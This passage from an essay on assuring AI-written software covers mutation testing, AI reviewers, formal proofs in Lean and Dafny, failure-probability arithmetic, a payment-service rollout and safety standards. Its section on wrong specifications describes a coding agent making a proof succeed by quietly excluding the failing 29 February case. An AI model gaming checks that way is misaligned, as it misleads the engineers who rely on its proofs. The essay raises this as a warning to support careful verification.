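Mutation testing plants faults in code to see whether the tests catch them, so it can't detect a misunderstanding that the code and tests share. Suppose a contract says that a subscription starting on 29 February renews on 28 February, but the agent assumes 1 March in both the code and the tests. The tests will catch every planted change to that date and score 100%, even though the date is wrong. Mutation testing also gives little indication of whether the tests would notice a missing feature, because it only changes existing code.

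### Review by people and by other models

Unlike the automated checks above, a human reviewer can ask whether the requirement itself makes sense. But when agents produce many changes, the reviewer has little time for each one.

Adding AI reviewers helps only if they miss different faults, and the many audits of the AI-written `make` probably missed the same ones. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from the same model family as the author will tend to miss the same faults as the author, particularly if it has no separate statement of what the code should do, because it can then check the code only against the code itself. Burns and colleagues recommend having one model write the code and a different model attack it. That should help somewhat, although programs written by different models also tend to fail on the same inputs.

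In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, Pandey describes a more careful process at Salesforce. Before writing code, the agent has to list its assumptions and open questions. It answers what it can from the existing code and refers product decisions to a person. Several AI reviewers then each examine the code before seeing one another's findings. A final AI judge can reject a change that passed the earlier checks but can't overturn a failure.

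On one feature, this process produced a single question for a person, which testing could not have answered: when a user disconnects a field from its data, should the program also delete the fixed text around it? The feature passed more than 4,500 tests, but Pandey gives no figures on faults found later. The example therefore shows that the process is workable, but not how many faults it prevents.

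### What AI can now prove

A formal proof can cover every possible input. An engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a person or an AI then proves that the program satisfies it. A small program called a kernel checks each step of the proof, so it doesn't matter whether an expert or an unreliable AI wrote the proof. Lean (2026) lists several kernels, written by different programmers, that can check one another's results.

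Proving software correct used to take far too much work for most projects. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary use.

The effort of proving code correct has since fallen quickly. In the 2025 paper that introduced VERINA, a set of 189 small verified-programming tasks, the best model proved fewer than 5% in a single attempt. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that proved or disproved the statement in all 189. It used an ordinary commercial model, Claude Fable 5, but could run hundreds of agents on one problem, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

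Ganguly and colleagues then made a harder test from 2,045 programs written in the language Rust and translated into Lean. Proofs about these programs must handle details such as numbers growing too large to store. The system proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements within a limit of 30 minutes each. The collection they drew on included some deliberately false statements, so not every unproved statement was a failure.

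Whole projects are harder still. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write and prove code for 43 projects based on real software. The best agent, running on GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 projects within the 90-minute limit. The others tended to need facts that hold across the whole program. In five cases, agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to prove. Those programs were correct, but a proof of correctness covers speed only if the specification includes it.

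The best-known example is zlib, a widely used compression library. de Moura reported in February 2026 that Claude had rewritten it in Lean with little human help and proved that decompressing any compressed file under 1 gigabyte returns the original. By June, the theorem held for whatever size limit the caller chose.

kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, then had Claude attack the new library without telling it about the proofs. After 105 million fuzzing runs, it had found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find one in the software that runs all Lean programs, which the proofs take for granted. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash the part of the library that reads ZIP archives, because the file claimed to contain an impossibly large amount of data. Nobody had proved anything about that part.

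### When the specification is wrong

A proven theorem may not cover everything a program needs to do. The zlib theorem would hold even if the program didn't compress anything, because a file left unchanged by both compression and decompression still matches the original. The project relied on zlib's existing tests to show that the new version did the same job as the old one.

Another risk is that an agent could make a proof succeed by excluding the case that fails. Suppose the billing program's specification requires a renewal date with the same day and month in the next year. No program can satisfy that for a start date of 29 February, so the attempted proof fails and exposes the problem, which is one of the main benefits of proof. But an agent aiming only for a successful proof could add the condition "if the start date is not 29 February". The proof would then succeed, but the program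 could still crash on that date.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* how misleading the word "verified" can be. They recreated a 2025 system that has an AI write programs in the verification language Dafny. On one set of exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, so Dafny had checked only basic properties, such as that the program would finish. The examples the system gave the model also lacked such statements, so the problem came more from the system's design than from the model.

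One system requires every program to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust exercises, and 14.8% failed on another. A specification can be too weak to rule out wrong answers. For example, if a program is supposed to find the largest number in a list but its specification only requires the answer to be at least zero, the program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still meet the specification.

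Ma and colleagues found that writing the specification is now the hard part. Claude fixed about 95% of the 500 problems when given a correct specification and 85% without one. When it had to write its own, it fixed no more than 85%. AI auditors accepted only 56% of the specifications it wrote. The rejected ones usually left out some of the functions that needed to change.

A team that uses proof therefore needs somebody other than the coding agent to write or review the specification. Mutation testing helps here too. If a deliberately broken program still satisfies the specification, the specification is too weak.

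### Failing rarely and having no faults

Proof and testing support different claims. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, a paper from City University in London, distinguish evidence that a program fails rarely from evidence that it has no faults at all. Let P be the probability that the program has no faults and θ its failure rate per use if it does have some. The chance that it gets through T uses without failing is

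P + (1 − P)(1 − θ)ᵀ

An engineer who relies only on the failure rate assumes that P is zero. Under that assumption, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero as T grows, however low the rate is. The table gives three of their examples.

| System | Uses over its lifetime | Failure rate per use | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown | 60 | 1 in 1,000 | 94% |
| One type of airliner | 3.6 million | 1 in 10 million | 70% |
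| One model of car | 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 5% |

If there is a 90% chance that a car's software has no dangerous faults, there is at least a 90% chance that it will never fail dangerously, however many trips the car makes. For software used billions of times, moderate confidence that it has no faults is more useful than an extremely low failure rate.

The 90% is hard to justify. Bertolino and Strigini say that an assessor needs statistics on how often similar programs, checked in the same way, turned out to be faulty, and that hardly anybody collected them. AI makes collecting them practical because one system can produce thousands of programs. The results from Vempaty and colleagues are an early example. If 11.5% of verified programs fail hidden tests, P is at most 88.5% for that system on those exercises.

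A high probability that a program has no faults also doesn't show how bad the program is if it does have one. The guidance software of the first Ariane 5 rocket had a fault that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have revealed it. So a team should still run its program in realistic tests, even if it has a proof that the program is correct.

### Releasing a payment service

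Suppose a company handles 200,000 card payments a day and an agent has written a replacement for its payment service. Staff can correct about two wrong payments a day, so the company sets a target of fewer than one wrong payment in 100,000. A payment is wrong if the service charges the wrong amount, charges twice or loses the money. By the zero-failure formula, the company needs 300,000 payments without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting the target.

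Engineers start by running the old and new services on three million past payments, with a simulated card network. If they find no unexplained differences, they can be 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than one such payment in a million. They add cases that are rare in the record, such as payments on 29 February. But the simulator can miss problems that occur with the real card network. If the real network takes a minute to answer, for instance, the new service might give up and charge the customer again. The company therefore decides to get all 300,000 payments from live use, without changing the code in the meantime.

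| Share of payments | Days | Payments | Expected failures at 1 in 10,000 | Expected failures at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 4,000 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 5 | 100,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 200,000 | 20 | 2 |

A service ten times worse than the target would almost certainly fail before it reached half of the customers. One that barely missed the target would have about a 5% chance of getting through all nine days.

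If the new service causes a single wrong payment, it is withdrawn and all traffic goes back to the old one. To apply this rule, engineers have to compare every payment with the bank's records, which may arrive a day late. They also have to keep the old service running and able to refund payments that the new one took. Even a service that fails only once in a million payments, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of being withdrawn.

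If the company withdraws the code after a failure and fixes it, the cautious assumption is that the fix made no difference, so the earlier payments still count. The company then needs 474,000 payments in total with no second failure.

Once everybody is using the new service, the rule has to allow for a few errors. A service exactly on target would make seven or more wrong payments on about one day in 220, so seven in a day is a reasonable trigger. The company should also add a small, separate program that blocks unusually large payments and repeated charges, because a $5 mistake and a $5 million mistake add equally to the failure rate. That program is simple enough to be a good candidate for a proof of correctness.

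A record of similar releases could shorten the trial. Suppose 36 of the last 40 services that passed the same checks had no serious fault, which suggests about an 88% chance that the next one will have none. Suppose also that each faulty service failed on at least 1 in 10,000 payments. If the new service handles 30,000 payments without a failure, the chance that it has such a fault is below 1%. But a company that has just switched to a new AI model may have no comparable record.

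A service that only advises needs much less evidence. Suppose it proposes payments, and a clerk reviews them and catches 90% of the mistakes. The service can then be wrong once in 10,000 proposals, and 30,000 correct proposals are enough evidence. The company has to measure what share of mistakes the clerk catches, perhaps by inserting known ones, because a clerk who approves everything provides no protection.

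If the software controlled a car's brakes, the company couldn't use customers to discover dangerous faults, and no affordable trial would be long enough to find them. It would need a strong argument that the dangerous faults are absent, based on a small design, proof and independent review of the specification. It would also need realistic testing in case that argument is wrong. Switching back to the old version wouldn't help a driver who is already braking, so the car would need a simple backup that works when the software fails.

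### What the rules require

Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced* observes that organisations built their assurance and purchasing rules for slower development. It recommends starting from existing frameworks, such as NIST's guide to secure software development, SP 800-218. The main safety standards are also close to Ayende's position, because they specify the evidence a maker must have, not who must write the code.

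DO-178C for aircraft (2011), the current edition of ISO 26262 for cars (2018), and IEC 62304 for medical devices (2006, amended 2015) all predate coding agents and contain no separate requirements for AI-written code. Newer guidance on AI in these industries mostly concerns products that contain an AI model, rather than ordinary code that an AI wrote.

The older standards still limit how a maker can use an agent. DO-178C requires engineers to trace code to requirements and test it against them. To skip a check because a tool produced the code, they have to show that the tool is trustworthy. That would be very difficult for a language model, which may give different answers to the same request, so in practice they have to check its code as they would a person's. ISO 26262 similarly requires makers to assess how likely later checks are to catch a tool's mistakes. IEC 62304 requires more evidence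 as the possible injury becomes more serious.

For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C also requires someone other than the developer to carry out many of the checks. The standard predates AI coding agents and does not address whether a second agent running the same model counts as someone else. Models often repeat one another's mistakes, so a maker should assume that the second agent doesn't count.

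The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network, except cars, certified aircraft equipment and medical devices, which have their own rules. Under the Act as adopted, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and most other duties begin in December 2027. These include assessing risks, testing products' security regularly and fixing vulnerabilities throughout a support period, usually at least five years. The Act's duties are the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

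The Act also forbids selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A new AI-written program can meet this requirement because nobody has examined it yet, so for new code the duties to assess and test matter more than the ban.
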